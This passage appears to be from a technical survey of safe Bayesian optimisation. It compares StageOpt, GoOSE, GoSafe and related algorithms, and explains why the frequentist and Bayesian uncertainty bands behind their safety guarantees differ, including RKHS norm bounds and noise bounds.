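Sui and colleagues tested StageOpt on random functions over a 25 × 25 grid, with either one or three safety functions. They drew 30 combinations of objective and safety functions, started from 10 safe seeds for each, and ran 100 steps. Stage one ended when the safe set had not grown for 10 steps, or after 80 steps at the latest. StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good inputs sooner. The test suited StageOpt because the safety functions had a tenth of the objective's amplitude, and a rule that compares raw confidence widths handles such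 differences in scale badly.

The researchers also tried constrained expected improvement, which looks for the largest expected gain among inputs that probably satisfy the constraints. Its safety condition applies to each step separately, so to match a failure probability of 0.1 over 100 steps, they allowed a failure probability of 0.001 per step. At that level, the method was too cautious to find the best input.

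StageOpt's safety theorem assumes sub-Gaussian noise, safe seeds, and safety functions that each have a bounded RKHS norm and are Lipschitz continuous with constant L_i. The paper states the norm condition as ‖q_i‖² ≤ B but uses B in the width factor as a bound on the norm itself. For B above 1, this only makes the band wider than necessary. If B is 0.25, however, the stated condition allows a norm of 0.5, twice the value used in the width factor. The theorem is correct if B bounds the norm, and this report uses that convention.

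The drawback of using two stages is that the first must finish before the second can begin. In the spinal stimulation trial, the physicians were confident that the algorithm had reached the whole safe region after somewhere between 300 and 400 iterations. If the best stimulation pattern had been close to the seed, most of that exploration would not have been needed to find it.

### GoOSE: expanding only where an optimiser wants to go

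Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), avoid this waste with an add-on called GoOSE, for goal-oriented safe exploration. GoOSE leaves the choice of promising inputs to an ordinary optimiser that knows nothing about safety, such as GP-UCB, and investigates safety only where that optimiser wants to go. With one safety function q, the procedure is:

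1. Ask the optimiser for a candidate x* among the inputs that might turn out to be safe.
2. If x* is in S_t, measure f there and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, pick uncertified inputs that would help to reach x*, and measure q at the most uncertain certified input that could certify one of them.
4. Update the band and both sets. If x* can no longer turn out to be safe, return to step 1; otherwise return to step 2.

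The inputs that might turn out to be safe form an optimistic set. GoOSE builds it outwards from S_t by repeated Lipschitz steps, and x joins if some z already in the set satisfies

u_t(z) − L · d(z, x) − ε ≥ h

GoOSE adds an input x to its certified set when some input z already in the set satisfies l_t(z) − L · d(z, x) ≥ h, where l_t is the lower confidence bound. It repeats this test until it can add no more inputs, whereas SafeOpt applies the test once per measurement. If the test can certify each input in a chain of m from the one before it, SafeOpt needs m − 1 rounds to reach the end and GoOSE needs one.

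The grid example from the previous section, with L = 5 and expanders at 0.4 and 0.6, shows how GoOSE and StageOpt choose measurements differently. Suppose the optimiser proposes input 0.2. The upper bound at 0.4 is 1.4, and subtracting 5 × 0.2 for the distance to 0.2 gives 0.4, so a measurement at 0.4 could certify 0.2. The upper bound at 0.6 is 1.3, and subtracting 5 × 0.4 gives −0.7, so GoOSE does not measure at 0.6 unless the optimiser later proposes an input to the right. StageOpt would measure at 0.6 as well, because it explores in every direction.

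If the optimiser keeps proposing distant inputs, GoOSE may explore everything that safe steps can reach, and its worst-case bound on the number of safety measurements has the same form as SafeOpt's. Apart from those measurements, the optimiser behaves as it would with a safe set fixed from the start, so it keeps its own convergence guarantees on that set.

GoOSE's safety theorem assumes safe seeds, sub-Gaussian noise and an RKHS norm of at most B for q. It obtains the Lipschitz constant from the same number, by measuring distance with the kernel:

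|q(x) − q(x')| ≤ B · d_k(x, x'), where d_k(x, x') = √(k(x, x) − 2k(x, x') + k(x', x'))

This holds for every function with norm at most B, so the user has one fewer constant to supply. But underestimating B now makes both the confidence band too narrow and the Lipschitz steps too long. In the one-measurement example, lowering B from 2 to 1 lengthens a Lipschitz step from 0.40 to 0.86 length scales, even with the band unchanged.

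In their experiments, Turchetta and colleagues certified inputs as safe directly from the GP's bounds, without using L. They first optimised random functions on a line of 200 points and on a 25 × 25 grid. GoOSE combined with GP-UCB approached the best safe value faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt, and its advantage was larger in two dimensions, where the safe set has a longer boundary to explore.

The largest test simulated a Mars rover looking for a path to a given destination while avoiding slopes steeper than 25 degrees, although the actual rover can manage 30. A position counted as safe only if the rover could also get back from it. Across 64 routes on terrain models of 16 Martian sites, GoOSE found a first path with 30.0% of the samples and 37.8% of the computing time per step that an earlier method without a destination needed. SEO, which also heads for the destination, needed 38.4% of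 the earlier method's samples and 518% of its computing time per step, but its exploration routes took much less effort to drive. The researchers fitted the kernel for each site to 1,000 noisy measurements at random locations. A satellite could supply such data in advance for terrain, but equivalent data is rarely available for a robot controller.

### GoSafe: crossing an unsafe gap with a backup controller

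All the algorithms described so far treat an experiment as a single event that is either safe or unsafe. But a robot's experiment lasts several seconds, and somebody can watch it and intervene. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses such interventions to reach safe controller settings that an unsafe region separates from the seed set.

GoSafe learns which settings are safe from which starting states. A state s describes the robot at one moment, for instance the angles of its joints and how fast they are changing. Each safety function q_i(x, s) is the lowest value that a safety measure takes during the whole run with setting x from state s, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. The algorithm certifies a new pair (x', s') if, for every i, some certified pair (x, s) satisfies

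l_t^i(x, s) − L_a · d(x, x') − L_s · (d(s, s') + η) ≥ h_i

Here L_a and L_s are Lipschitz constants for settings and states, and η allows for rounding the state to a grid. GoSafe begins with ordinary SafeOpt steps from the normal starting state. It then tries certified pairs with other starting states, to learn where a backup controller would work. Only after that does it try uncertified settings:

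1. Choose an uncertified setting x and a starting state from which some other setting is certified.
2. Run x and monitor the state.
3. If the state reaches the edge of the certified states, switch to a setting certified for that state, and mark x as stopped.
4. If the run ends without a switch, add x with its starting state to the safe set.

During such a trial, the algorithm has no certificate for the setting it is running. Only the backup's certificate at the moment of the switch protects the robot, and that certificate is again a lower confidence bound. If the bound is too high, the backup may fail. Step 4 adds a setting after a single successful run, which is sound only if the same setting and starting state always produce the same motion.

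The safety theorem assumes that the safety functions have an RKHS norm of at most B over settings and states together, that the noise is sub-Gaussian, and that the user knows both Lipschitz constants. The robot's motion must follow a deterministic, Lipschitz-continuous law. The algorithm must also be able to observe the state continuously, and the seeds must be safe with a small margin for the rounding. To guarantee the global optimum, Baumann and colleagues also require the best controller's motion to stay within the states for which GoSafe can learn a backup. GoSafe would always interrupt a controller that left these states, even briefly, however well it performed.

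GoSafe was tested on a Furuta pendulum, a rotating arm that has to balance a pole, where it tuned two gains. After 20 steps of SafeOpt, the algorithm spent 100 steps on other starting states and then began its global search. Most of the global trials ended with a switch to the backup. Eventually one succeeded in a second safe region, where the algorithm found a slightly better controller than the best one in the first region. The pole never dropped in several runs of the whole procedure.

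Constrained expected improvement found a similar controller in 28 steps in one run and 18 in another, with 10 and 7 failures respectively. Baumann and colleagues had given it a length scale ten times as long to speed up its exploration, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the safety test. It does show that a laboratory whose pendulum can withstand failures would take more than 120 steps to avoid them, instead of fewer than 30 if it allowed them.

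The implementation differed from the theorem in two ways that matter for safety. The sensors reported the state 50 times per second instead of continuously, so the algorithm switched as soon as the lower bound on the remaining distance fell below 1 (the largest possible distance is about 1.57). The algorithm also entered 0 in the GP for every interrupted run. These zeros are placeholders, not measurements with sub-Gaussian noise, so the theorem does not guarantee its confidence band for data that include them.

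Sukhija and colleagues later made the middle stage more efficient with GoSafeOpt. When a controller completes a safe run, it has continued safely from every state it passed through. GoSafeOpt records these states and can use that controller as a backup from them, so it needs no separate experiments from other starting states. The GP then takes only the controller settings as inputs, which makes the method practical for robots with many state variables. Because GoSafeOpt checks the state at intervals, its safety theorem assumes a known limit on how far the state can move between two checks, in addition to the norm bound and the Lipschitz constants.

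### The grid and the number of dimensions

SafeOpt's safety test would work in a continuous space, but its expander test counts uncertified inputs, which is possible only if D is finite. The proof of full exploration also assumes that D is finite, so that the safe set can grow only a limited number of times.

The quadrotor's grid had 10,000 points, from 100 values for each of two gains. If half of the points are certified, checking every certified input against every uncertified one takes 25 million comparisons. With four gains at the same spacing, the grid has 100 million points and the number of comparisons rises to 2.5 × 10¹⁵. The version of the test without L needs even more computation.

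A coarser grid helps only if neighbouring points remain close enough for one to certify the next as safe. In the one-measurement example, direct certification reached 0.46 length scales, which is 0.023 for the quadrotor's length scale of 0.05. Covering a range 0.7 wide at that spacing takes about 30 points per gain, which means 900 points for two gains and 729 million for six.

Berkenkamp and colleagues name a second obstacle in high dimensions, which is choosing a suitable GP prior. Neither removing the grid nor using a faster computer makes that choice easier.

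Researchers have tried several ways to avoid the grid. Berkenkamp and colleagues mention a heuristic by Duivenvoorden and colleagues (2017) that replaces it with a particle swarm, a population of candidate inputs that moves through the continuous space in search of wide intervals. Kirschner and colleagues (2019) proposed searching along one line at a time, so each search is one-dimensional however many parameters there are. Both approaches can keep the lower-bound test and change only how the algorithm looks for its next input, in which case the safety argument still applies. An additive kernel changes the model. It represents f as a sum of functions that each depend on only a few parameters, so measurements remain informative over longer distances, but the safety certificate then depends on that sum being right. If two gains are harmless separately but unstable together, and the kernel puts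 them in different groups, the confidence band can wrongly indicate that the combination is safe.

### Choosing measurements by information about safety

Bottero and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, remove the expander set altogether. They certify an input from its own lower bound, and then ask which certified measurement would reveal most about whether some other input is safe:

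x_t = the input x in S_t that maximises, over all z in D, I(y_x ; [f(z) ≥ h])

Here y_x is the measurement the algorithm would get at x, and [f(z) ≥ h] is 1 if z is safe and 0 if not. The mutual information I is how much observing the first quantity is expected to reduce uncertainty about the second. For optimisation, they combine this criterion with a similar one for information about the maximum of f.

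In the one-measurement example, the rule favours inputs z whose safety is uncertain but which are close enough to learn about from a measurement near the seed. With h = 0, an input 0.46 length scales away has a 97.7% chance of being safe under the model, so only 0.16 bits of uncertainty remain. At 1.26 length scales the chance is 69%, which leaves 0.89 bits. An input very far away has the full bit of uncertainty, but a measurement near the seed would reveal almost nothing about it.

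This rule requires no counting, so a numerical optimiser can search over x and z in a continuous space. The search gets harder as f gains parameters, because x and z each have one coordinate per parameter. If the optimiser misses the best pair, the measurement is less informative but is still taken at a certified input. The safety theorem assumes sub-Gaussian noise, a safe seed and a known bound on the RKHS norm of f, but it doesn't need a separate Lipschitz constant.

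The table compares the safety tests and what each theorem assumes about the functions that define safety. All the theorems also assume safe seeds. The original SafeOpt theorem assumes bounded noise, and the others assume sub-Gaussian noise.

| Algorithm | Safety rule | Use of L | Assumption on the safety functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | l_t(x) − L · d(x, x') ≥ h for some certified x | Required | RKHS norm at most B; Lipschitz with constant L |
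| SafeOpt-MC, full theorem | The same test for every safety function | Required | Combined norm, including the objective, at most B; Lipschitz with constant L |
| SafeOpt-MC, practical version | Own lower bound at least h_i for every i | None | Combined norm, including the objective, at most B |
| StageOpt | The SafeOpt-MC test with separate constants | One per safety function; optional in practice | Norm of each at most B; Lipschitz with constant L_i |
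| GoOSE | The SafeOpt test, repeated until no input joins | L = B in the kernel's distance; dropped in experiments | Norm at most B |
| GoSafe | The SafeOpt test on pairs of setting and state; certified backup during other trials | One constant for settings, one for states | Norm over pairs at most B; Lipschitz in both; deterministic motion |
| GoSafeOpt | The SafeOpt test on settings; backups from recorded states | One constant for settings, one for states | Norm at most B; Lipschitz in both; limited movement between checks |
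| Information-theoretic method | Own lower bound at least h | None | Norm at most B |

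## Two meanings of an uncertainty band

Gaussian-process regression gives an interval at every input. Under the model, f(x) given the data has a normal distribution with mean μ_t(x) and standard deviation σ_t(x), so it lies within two standard deviations of the mean with probability 95.4%. Fixing β at 2 would use this interval in SafeOpt's safety test, but the safety theorems need a different kind of guarantee. They obtain it from the bound B on the RKHS norm, which they all assume.

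### A random function or a fixed one

The 95.4% is a Bayesian probability, and the interval is a credible interval. If we drew a function from the GP prior, measured it with noise and computed the interval, and did this many times with a new function each time, 95.4% of the intervals would contain the function's true value. A frequentist bound concerns repetitions in which the function stays the same and only the noise changes, and its coverage must hold for every function in a stated class.

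The two can differ greatly for a particular function. In the one-measurement example, the function values at x_1 and at a second input 0.46 length scales away had covariance 0.90. Suppose f is 1 at x_1 and −0.1 at the second input, and an engineer repeats the measurement at x_1 with fresh noise of standard deviation 0.1. The posterior mean at the second input varies around 0.89, and the posterior standard deviation there is always 0.445. The band with β = 2 then misses the true value in about 87% of repetitions. With h = 0, its lower edge reaches the threshold in about half of the repetitions, and in those direct certification would wrongly declare the second input safe.

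This doesn't contradict the 95.4%. Of the functions in the prior that equal 1 at x_1, only about 1% are as low as −0.1 at the second input, so the band can fail on nearly every repetition for those functions and still reach 95.4% in the Bayesian average. That average doesn't help an engineer whose machine has such a function.

### Every input and every step

SafeOpt's proof requires one event that covers the whole run:

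P[ |f(x) − μ_{t−1}(x)| ≤ β_t σ_{t−1}(x) for all x in D and all t ≥ 1 ] ≥ 1 − δ

Both occurrences of "for all" are inside the probability. A band can satisfy the inequality with probability 95% at each input separately and still miss the function somewhere almost every time. For example, if the errors at 100 inputs were independent and normal, each lower edge at β = 2 would be too high with probability 2.3%, but at least one of the 100 would be too high with probability 90%. On a fine grid, neighbouring errors are strongly correlated, so the probability of at least one such error is lower than 90%, but still well above 2.3%.

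Certifying only a few inputs doesn't avoid this problem, because the algorithm selects the inputs with the highest lower bounds. Among many inputs whose true values are slightly below h, it certifies exactly those whose lower bounds are too high.

Time has a similar effect, because every measurement produces a new band that could miss the true value. Someone who computes a 95% interval for a mean after each of ten measurements has about a 19% chance that at least one of the intervals misses it. If the measurements at a single input continue forever, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the estimate's error eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of σ_t, so no constant β is large enough. In the original SafeOpt, a single such miss is also permanent because the lower bounds never fall.

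The algorithm also chooses inputs using past data, which makes the error harder to bound. If an engineer fixes all inputs in advance, the posterior mean is a weighted sum of the measurements with known weights, and its error is easy to bound. When earlier readings determine where to measure next, the weights depend on the noise. Suppose a rule measures an input once, and measures it again only if the first reading is below the true value. Low first readings are then averaged with a second reading, but high ones are kept as they are, so the estimate is too high by about 0.2 noise standard deviations on average. SafeOpt's rule is less crude, but past noise still influences whether it returns to an input, since the readings determine which inputs are expanders and potential maximisers.

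This last difficulty disappears for a Bayesian. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, the long version of the 2010 paper on GP-UCB, note that the past readings determine the past inputs, so conditioning on the readings fixes the inputs too. The distribution of f given the data is then exactly the posterior, however the algorithm chose the inputs. At one input and one step, f(x) lies outside the band with probability at most exp(−β_t²/2). To cover every input and step, they allow step t a total failure probability of 6δ/(π²t²) and divide it equally among the inputs. These probabilities sum to δ over all steps, and the resulting width is β_t = √(2 log(|D|π²t²/6δ)).

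For 2,500 inputs and δ = 0.05, this gives a β of about 4.8 at the first step and 6.4 at the hundredth. This proof therefore doesn't support a constant β of 2, even when the prior is exactly right.

If f is fixed, it has no posterior distribution, so this proof does not apply. Frequentist proofs instead assume that each noise term has mean zero given everything before it, including the choice of x_t. They must also restrict the class of functions, because otherwise f could take any value at an unmeasured input.

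### The RKHS and its norm

The class that these proofs use is a ball in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, describe how to build this space from the kernel. Holding one argument of the kernel at x_i leaves a function k(·, x_i) of the other, which for the squared exponential kernel is a bump centred on x_i. Weighted sums of finitely many such functions have the form

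f = a_1 k(·, x_1) + … + a_n k(·, x_n)

and the squared norm of such a sum is

‖f‖_k² = the sum of a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j) over all i and j

The RKHS consists of these sums and the limits of sequences of them that converge in this norm. Each kernel has exactly one RKHS. The posterior mean of a zero-mean GP is such a sum, so it always belongs to the RKHS. In the one-measurement example, the mean is 0.990 · k(·, x_1), which has norm 0.990.

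On finitely many inputs, the norm depends only on the function's values there. If f is the vector of those values and K is the matrix of covariances among the inputs, which must be invertible, then

‖f‖_k² = fᵀK⁻¹f

With two inputs of prior variance 1 and correlation ρ, a function with values a and b has squared norm

‖f‖_k² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²) = (a + b)² / (2(1 + ρ)) + (a − b)² / (2(1 − ρ))

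When ρ is 0.99, the denominators on the right are 3.98 and 0.02, so a difference between the two values adds 199 times as much to the squared norm as a sum of the same size. Under the squared exponential kernel, two points have this correlation when they are 0.14 length scales apart. Neighbouring gain settings on the quadrotor's 100 × 100 grid would also have this correlation under that kernel, at the length scale of 0.05 that the engineers chose.

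| Values at the two inputs | Largest absolute value | Difference | RKHS norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 7.09 |
| 1 and −1 | 1 | 2 | 14.14 |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.41 |

The first three functions have the same maximum absolute value but very different norms. The fourth never exceeds 0.1 in absolute value, yet its norm is larger than that of the constant function with value 1.

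In the absence of noise, the norm gives a valid band directly. Kanagawa and colleagues show that the posterior standard deviation at x is the largest possible error at x for functions of norm 1. A function with a larger norm can have a proportionally larger error:

|f(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ ‖f‖_k σ_t(x)

If the user knows that ‖f‖_k ≤ B and the measurements are noise-free, a band with β = B is certain to contain f at every input and every step, however the algorithm chose its inputs. In the two-input case, suppose f has values 1 and 0, and a noise-free measurement reveals the 1. The model then predicts 0.99 at the other input, with a standard deviation of 0.141. The prediction is wrong by 7.02 standard deviations, just within the limit of 7.09 set by the norm, and a band with β = 2 misses the true value by a wide margin. With noisy data, β needs an extra term to account for the noise.

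### Why a maximum value and a Lipschitz constant are not enough

A bound on the norm limits the size and steepness of f. At any input, |f(x)| is at most ‖f‖_k √k(x, x), and the Lipschitz steps in GoOSE rely on a similar inequality for the difference between f's values at two inputs. However, limits on size and steepness do not give a bound on the norm, so an engineer may know that a controller's score is between 0 and 1 and changes slowly with the gains but still be unable to bound its norm.

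The reason becomes clear when the function is split into waves of different frequencies. For the common kernels whose values depend only on the difference between two inputs, Kanagawa and colleagues give the squared norm as an integral over frequencies:

‖f‖_k² ∝ ∫ |F(ω)|² / S(ω) dω

Here F is the Fourier transform of f, and S is the Fourier transform of the kernel. Because S becomes small at high frequencies, a wave contributes more to the norm the faster it oscillates. In one dimension, under the squared exponential kernel, a ripple with a wavelength of one length scale contributes about 19,000 times as much to the norm as a very slow wave of the same amplitude and extent. Under the Matérn kernel with smoothness 5/2, it contributes about 27 times as much.

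A ripple with amplitude 0.01 and a wavelength of one length scale changes f by at most 0.01, and its slope never exceeds about 0.06 per length scale, so it would be hard to notice among readings with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Its norm under the squared exponential kernel is still about 190 times that of a slow wave of amplitude 1 over the same range. A function with a kink can have a small Lipschitz constant, but it does not belong to this kernel's RKHS, because every function in that space is infinitely differentiable.

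The norm also depends on the units of f and the prior variance. Doubling f doubles its norm, and doubling the prior standard deviation with f fixed halves it. A value such as B = 2 therefore has no meaning until the user has fully specified the kernel.

### Functions drawn from the prior

Functions drawn from a GP with a squared exponential or Matérn kernel on a continuous domain almost never belong to the RKHS of the same kernel.

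On an n-point grid, the values of a draw form a normal vector f with covariance matrix K. The expected squared norm is then

E[fᵀK⁻¹f] = trace(K⁻¹K) = n

The calculation gives n for every kernel with an invertible matrix K, whatever its length scale. As the grid becomes finer, a draw's norm grows without limit, roughly as √n. *Scale estimation and rate-unbiasedness for Gaussian processes under smoothness misspecification* (2021) uses a theorem that M. F. Driscoll proved in 1973 to show that draws lie outside the RKHS with probability one if the RKHS is infinite-dimensional.

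Brownian motion, the path of a randomly moving particle, makes this easy to check. Its kernel on the interval from 0 to 1 is min(x, x'), and the squared norm of a function that starts at 0 is the integral of its squared slope. Divide the interval into n equal steps. Over each step, the path changes by a random amount with variance 1/n, so its squared slope averages (1/n)/(1/n²) = n. Each step has length 1/n, so it adds 1 to the integral on average, and the n steps add n. This total grows without bound as the steps get finer.

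Draws from other kernels behave similarly, although they may look smooth. Kanagawa and colleagues explain that draws usually belong to a slightly larger RKHS, generated by a different kernel. This helps reconcile the two theories of regression, but it doesn't provide a finite B for the kernel SafeOpt uses.

Sui and colleagues used both assumptions in their 2015 paper. Their theorem requires a fixed function of bounded norm, while their description of the algorithm models f as a sample from a GP. The random test functions in their first experiment match the Bayesian prior. On the experiment's grid of 2,500 points, a draw's squared norm has mean 2,500 and standard deviation 71, so nearly all the test functions have norms between 48 and 52.

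For the theorem to cover these functions, B would therefore have to be about 52, and β would be larger still. With β = 50 in the one-measurement example, the lower bound is −3.98 even at the measured input, and it takes about 25 repetitions of the same reading to raise it to 0. The small number of unsafe samples in that experiment is evidence about a narrower band on functions from the prior, and it provides little information about the band in the theorem.

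### What a finite grid does and does not settle

Sui and colleagues remark in a footnote that the norm assumption holds automatically when D is finite and the kernel is universal. A kernel is universal if its RKHS contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function, as with the squared exponential kernel. The claim is true because a universal kernel gives an invertible matrix K on any finite set of distinct inputs, so fᵀK⁻¹f is finite for any values of f.

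That makes the norm finite, but the user still doesn't know how large it is. Suppose the user knows only that f is between −1 and 1. For two inputs with correlation 0.99, the largest possible norm is 14.1. Under the squared exponential kernel, adding a third input in line with the first two, at the same spacing, raises it to 141, which is reached when f takes the values 1, −1 and 1. On a fine grid of thousands of inputs, this limit is far too large to be useful in a safety test, and it depends on how many points the user put on the grid.

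SafeOpt's theorem requires a specific bound B on the RKHS norm of f before the first measurement. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, call membership in the RKHS mostly harmless but the need for a known norm bound a severe limitation. Data from a few inputs can't provide this bound. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that the smallest norm consistent with exact values at finitely many inputs is only a lower bound on the norm of f, because f may vary more between those inputs.

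### The case for treating the function as random

If f is a draw from the prior, the user doesn't need B. Srinivas and colleagues prove separate theorems for drawn functions and for fixed functions in the RKHS, and point out that neither theorem implies the other. For drawn functions on a grid, the width depends only on the number of inputs, the step and δ, all of which the user knows. It doesn't depend on the maximum information gain, which is awkward to compute.

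Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, extend this approach to continuous domains with noisy measurements. Their proof places an imaginary grid over the domain, bounds the error at its points as Srinivas and colleagues do, and then uses the continuity of f, μ_t and σ_t to bound the error between the points. With probability at least 1 − δ, every x satisfies

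|f(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ √(2 log(M/δ)) σ_t(x) + γ(τ)

where τ is the spacing of the imaginary grid, M is the number of points needed to cover the domain at that spacing, and γ(τ) is a correction for the gaps, unrelated to the information gain γ_t.

The grid can be extremely fine because the algorithm never has to search it. On a unit square with δ = 0.05, the factor multiplying σ_t is 5.8 for a spacing of 0.001 and 7.8 for a spacing of one millionth. The correction requires a Lipschitz constant for f. Lederer and colleagues show how to derive one from the kernel, with a small additional probability of failure, so the user can compute every term. Their theorem covers a single data set, but SafeOpt could divide δ among its steps as before.

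They also argue that the RKHS is small compared with the support of the prior, which is the set of functions that draws from the prior can approximate arbitrarily closely. For the squared exponential kernel, the support contains every continuous function, while the RKHS contains only very smooth ones. This comparison is less favourable to the prior than it appears, because functions in that RKHS can also approximate every continuous function arbitrarily closely.

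The practical argument for the Bayesian bound is stronger. The constants in the frequentist bounds are so hard to obtain that control engineers usually replace them with heuristic values, and a bound they can compute under a stated prior is better than a theorem they rarely apply as stated. In some settings, the prior can also be tested. A clinic with response curves from several hundred earlier patients could check whether the curves resemble draws from the GP. If they do, and future patients come from the same population, δ limits the proportion of searches that go wrong.

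### Why a particular robot is not a draw from the prior

Fiedler and colleagues reject the probabilistic setting for SafeOpt because the algorithm optimizes one fixed, unknown function, and only the data are random. Wenzel and colleagues raise the same objection for learning-based control in general.

Suppose that a robot suddenly loses stability between two neighboring gain settings, so its score drops from 1 to 0, although the kernel gives the two scores a correlation of 0.99. This pair of scores has a norm of about 7.09. Under the prior, a norm at least that large has a probability of about 1 in 80 billion, so such robots have almost no effect on the Bayesian average. But after a noise-free measurement of the 1, the Bayesian band for a 2,500-point grid, with a β of about 5, excludes the 0 every time the experiment is repeated on this robot. If the engineer chose the kernel for convenience,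 the small prior probability is no reason to think that such robots are rare.

Calling f fixed does not settle the matter either, because a Bayesian can accept that the robot is a single object and use the prior to describe what the engineer knows about it. The objection then becomes that δ is only as reliable as that description. In controller tuning, the prior is usually a standard kernel with a length scale that somebody picked, and there is no population of robots to check it against.

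Even when the prior is accurate, a Bayesian guarantee limits only the average risk across patients, so an individual patient's risk can be much higher. Suppose that 5% of searches in a population of patients lead to a painful stimulation. Every patient might face a 5% risk, or one patient in twenty might be almost certain to be hurt while the others face almost no risk. A Bayesian guarantee with δ = 0.05 permits both. The frequentist guarantee limits the risk to 5% for each patient whose response function satisfies its assumptions.

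Those assumptions include ‖f‖_k ≤ B, which is a claim about the same unknown function. For the robot whose score drops from 1 to 0, this inequality is false for any B below 7.09, so a user who sets B = 2 has no more protection than one who trusts the prior.

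## How wide a valid frequentist band has to be

Suppose the user does know a number B that is at least the RKHS norm of f. With noise-free measurements, β = B is then wide enough at every input and every step, and noise adds a second term. At step t, when SafeOpt has made t − 1 measurements, the band is valid with

β_t = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K_{t−1}/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

Here R is the noise scale, λ the model's noise variance, K_{t−1} the covariance matrix of the inputs measured so far, and det the determinant. The user fixes B, R, λ and δ before the search, and the algorithm computes the determinant during it. SafeOpt's original theorem uses a much wider band, about 33 times as wide in the example below.

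### Bias and noise

After t measurements, the posterior mean at x is a weighted sum w_1 y_1 + … + w_t y_t, where the weights are the entries of (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x). Each y_i equals f(x_i) + ε_i, so the error has two parts:

f(x) − μ_t(x) = [f(x) − w_1 f(x_1) − … − w_t f(x_t)] − [w_1 ε_1 + … + w_t ε_t]

The first bracket is the bias, the error that would remain if all the noise happened to be zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most the norm of f times the norm of the function k(·, x) − w_1 k(·, x_1) − … − w_t k(·, x_t). The formula for the norm of such sums, from the previous section, gives this function a squared norm of σ_t²(x) − λ(w_1² + … + w_t²). Therefore

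|bias| ≤ B √( σ_t²(x) − λ(w_1² + … + w_t²) ) ≤ B σ_t(x)

The second bracket is the noise. If the engineer fixed all the inputs in advance, the weights are fixed too, and the sum is sub-Gaussian with scale R √(w_1² + … + w_t²). The expression under the root in the bias bound cannot be negative, so this scale is at most (R/√λ) σ_t(x). At one input and one step, the band then contains f(x) with probability at least 1 − δ if

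β = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(2/δ))

*Open Problem* (Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi, 2021) gives this width for measurements planned in advance. The width holds for only one input at one step, and it doesn't apply to SafeOpt because SafeOpt's inputs depend on earlier noise.

### A bound on the noise for the whole run

The case of a single input measured again and again shows how the proof deals with noise. Let S_t = ε_1 + … + ε_t be the accumulated noise. For any fixed number ν, consider

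exp(ν S_t − ν²R²t/2)

This quantity starts at 1 and is never negative. Because the noise is sub-Gaussian, the quantity's expected next value, given everything so far, is at most its present value, which makes it a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This bound covers all steps at once, so the proof does not have to divide δ among them.

The most informative choice of ν depends on S_t, which nobody knows in advance. The proof therefore averages the expression over all ν, weighting them by a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(λR²). The average is again a supermartingale that starts at 1, and the integral has a closed form:

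M_t = (1 + t/λ)^(−1/2) · exp( S_t² / (2R²(t + λ)) )

As long as M_t stays below 1/δ, the accumulated noise satisfies

|S_t| ≤ R √( (t + λ) (ln(1 + t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)) )

Statisticians call this a self-normalised bound, because it compares the noise with a scale that grows with the data.

With several inputs, a function g takes the place of the number ν, and the expression becomes

exp( g(x_1)ε_1 + … + g(x_t)ε_t − R²(g(x_1)² + … + g(x_t)²)/2 )

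The algorithm may choose x_t in the light of all earlier noise. By the time ε_t arrives, x_t is settled, and ε_t still averages zero, so the expression remains a supermartingale. The proof now averages over functions g drawn from a GP with kernel k/(λR²). These random functions are only a device for computing the average, and f itself stays fixed throughout. If e_t is the vector of the first t noise terms, Ville's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all t,

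e_tᵀ K_t (K_t + λI)⁻¹ e_t ≤ R² ( ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again shows that the noise part of the posterior mean at any x is at most σ_t(x)/√λ times the square root of the left-hand side, so one bound on the noise vector covers every input in D, however many there are. Adding the bias bound B σ_t(x) gives the width factor stated at the start of the section.

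### Information gain

The determinant measures how much the algorithm has learned. Half its logarithm, ½ ln det(I + K_t/λ), is the information gain, meaning the mutual information between the measurements and the function under the GP model. Srinivas and colleagues show that it adds up measurement by measurement:

½ ln det(I + K_t/λ) = ½ ln(1 + σ_0²(x_1)/λ) + … + ½ ln(1 + σ_{t−1}²(x_t)/λ)

A measurement contributes more when the model's variance at that input was higher beforehand. With a prior variance of 1 and λ = 0.01, the first measurement contributes 2.31. A second one contributes 0.34 at the same input, or another 2.31 at an unrelated input.

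The maximum information gain γ_t is the largest total that any t inputs in D could give. Metelli, Drago and Mussi (2025), in *Generalized Kernelized Bandits*, use separate symbols for this maximum and for the gain from the inputs the algorithm actually chose. Replacing the actual gain with the maximum yields a wider band that the user can fix before the run:

β_t = B + (R/√λ) √( 2γ_{t−1} + 2 ln(1/δ) )

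Suppose a run makes 30 measurements, with λ = 0.01, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. If they are all at one input, the information gain is 4.0 and the noise term in the width factor is 4.1. If they are at 30 unrelated inputs, the gain is 69 and the noise term is 12.2. A real search falls in between, but a formula based on γ_t has to use the worst case.

Smoother kernels have smaller gains, because a few measurements then determine most of the function. Srinivas and colleagues derived these growth rates for a problem with d parameters:

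- Linear kernel: γ_t grows no faster than d ln t.
- Squared exponential kernel: no faster than (ln t)^(d+1).
- Matérn kernel with smoothness ν > 1: no faster than t^(d(d+1)/(2ν + d(d+1))) ln t.

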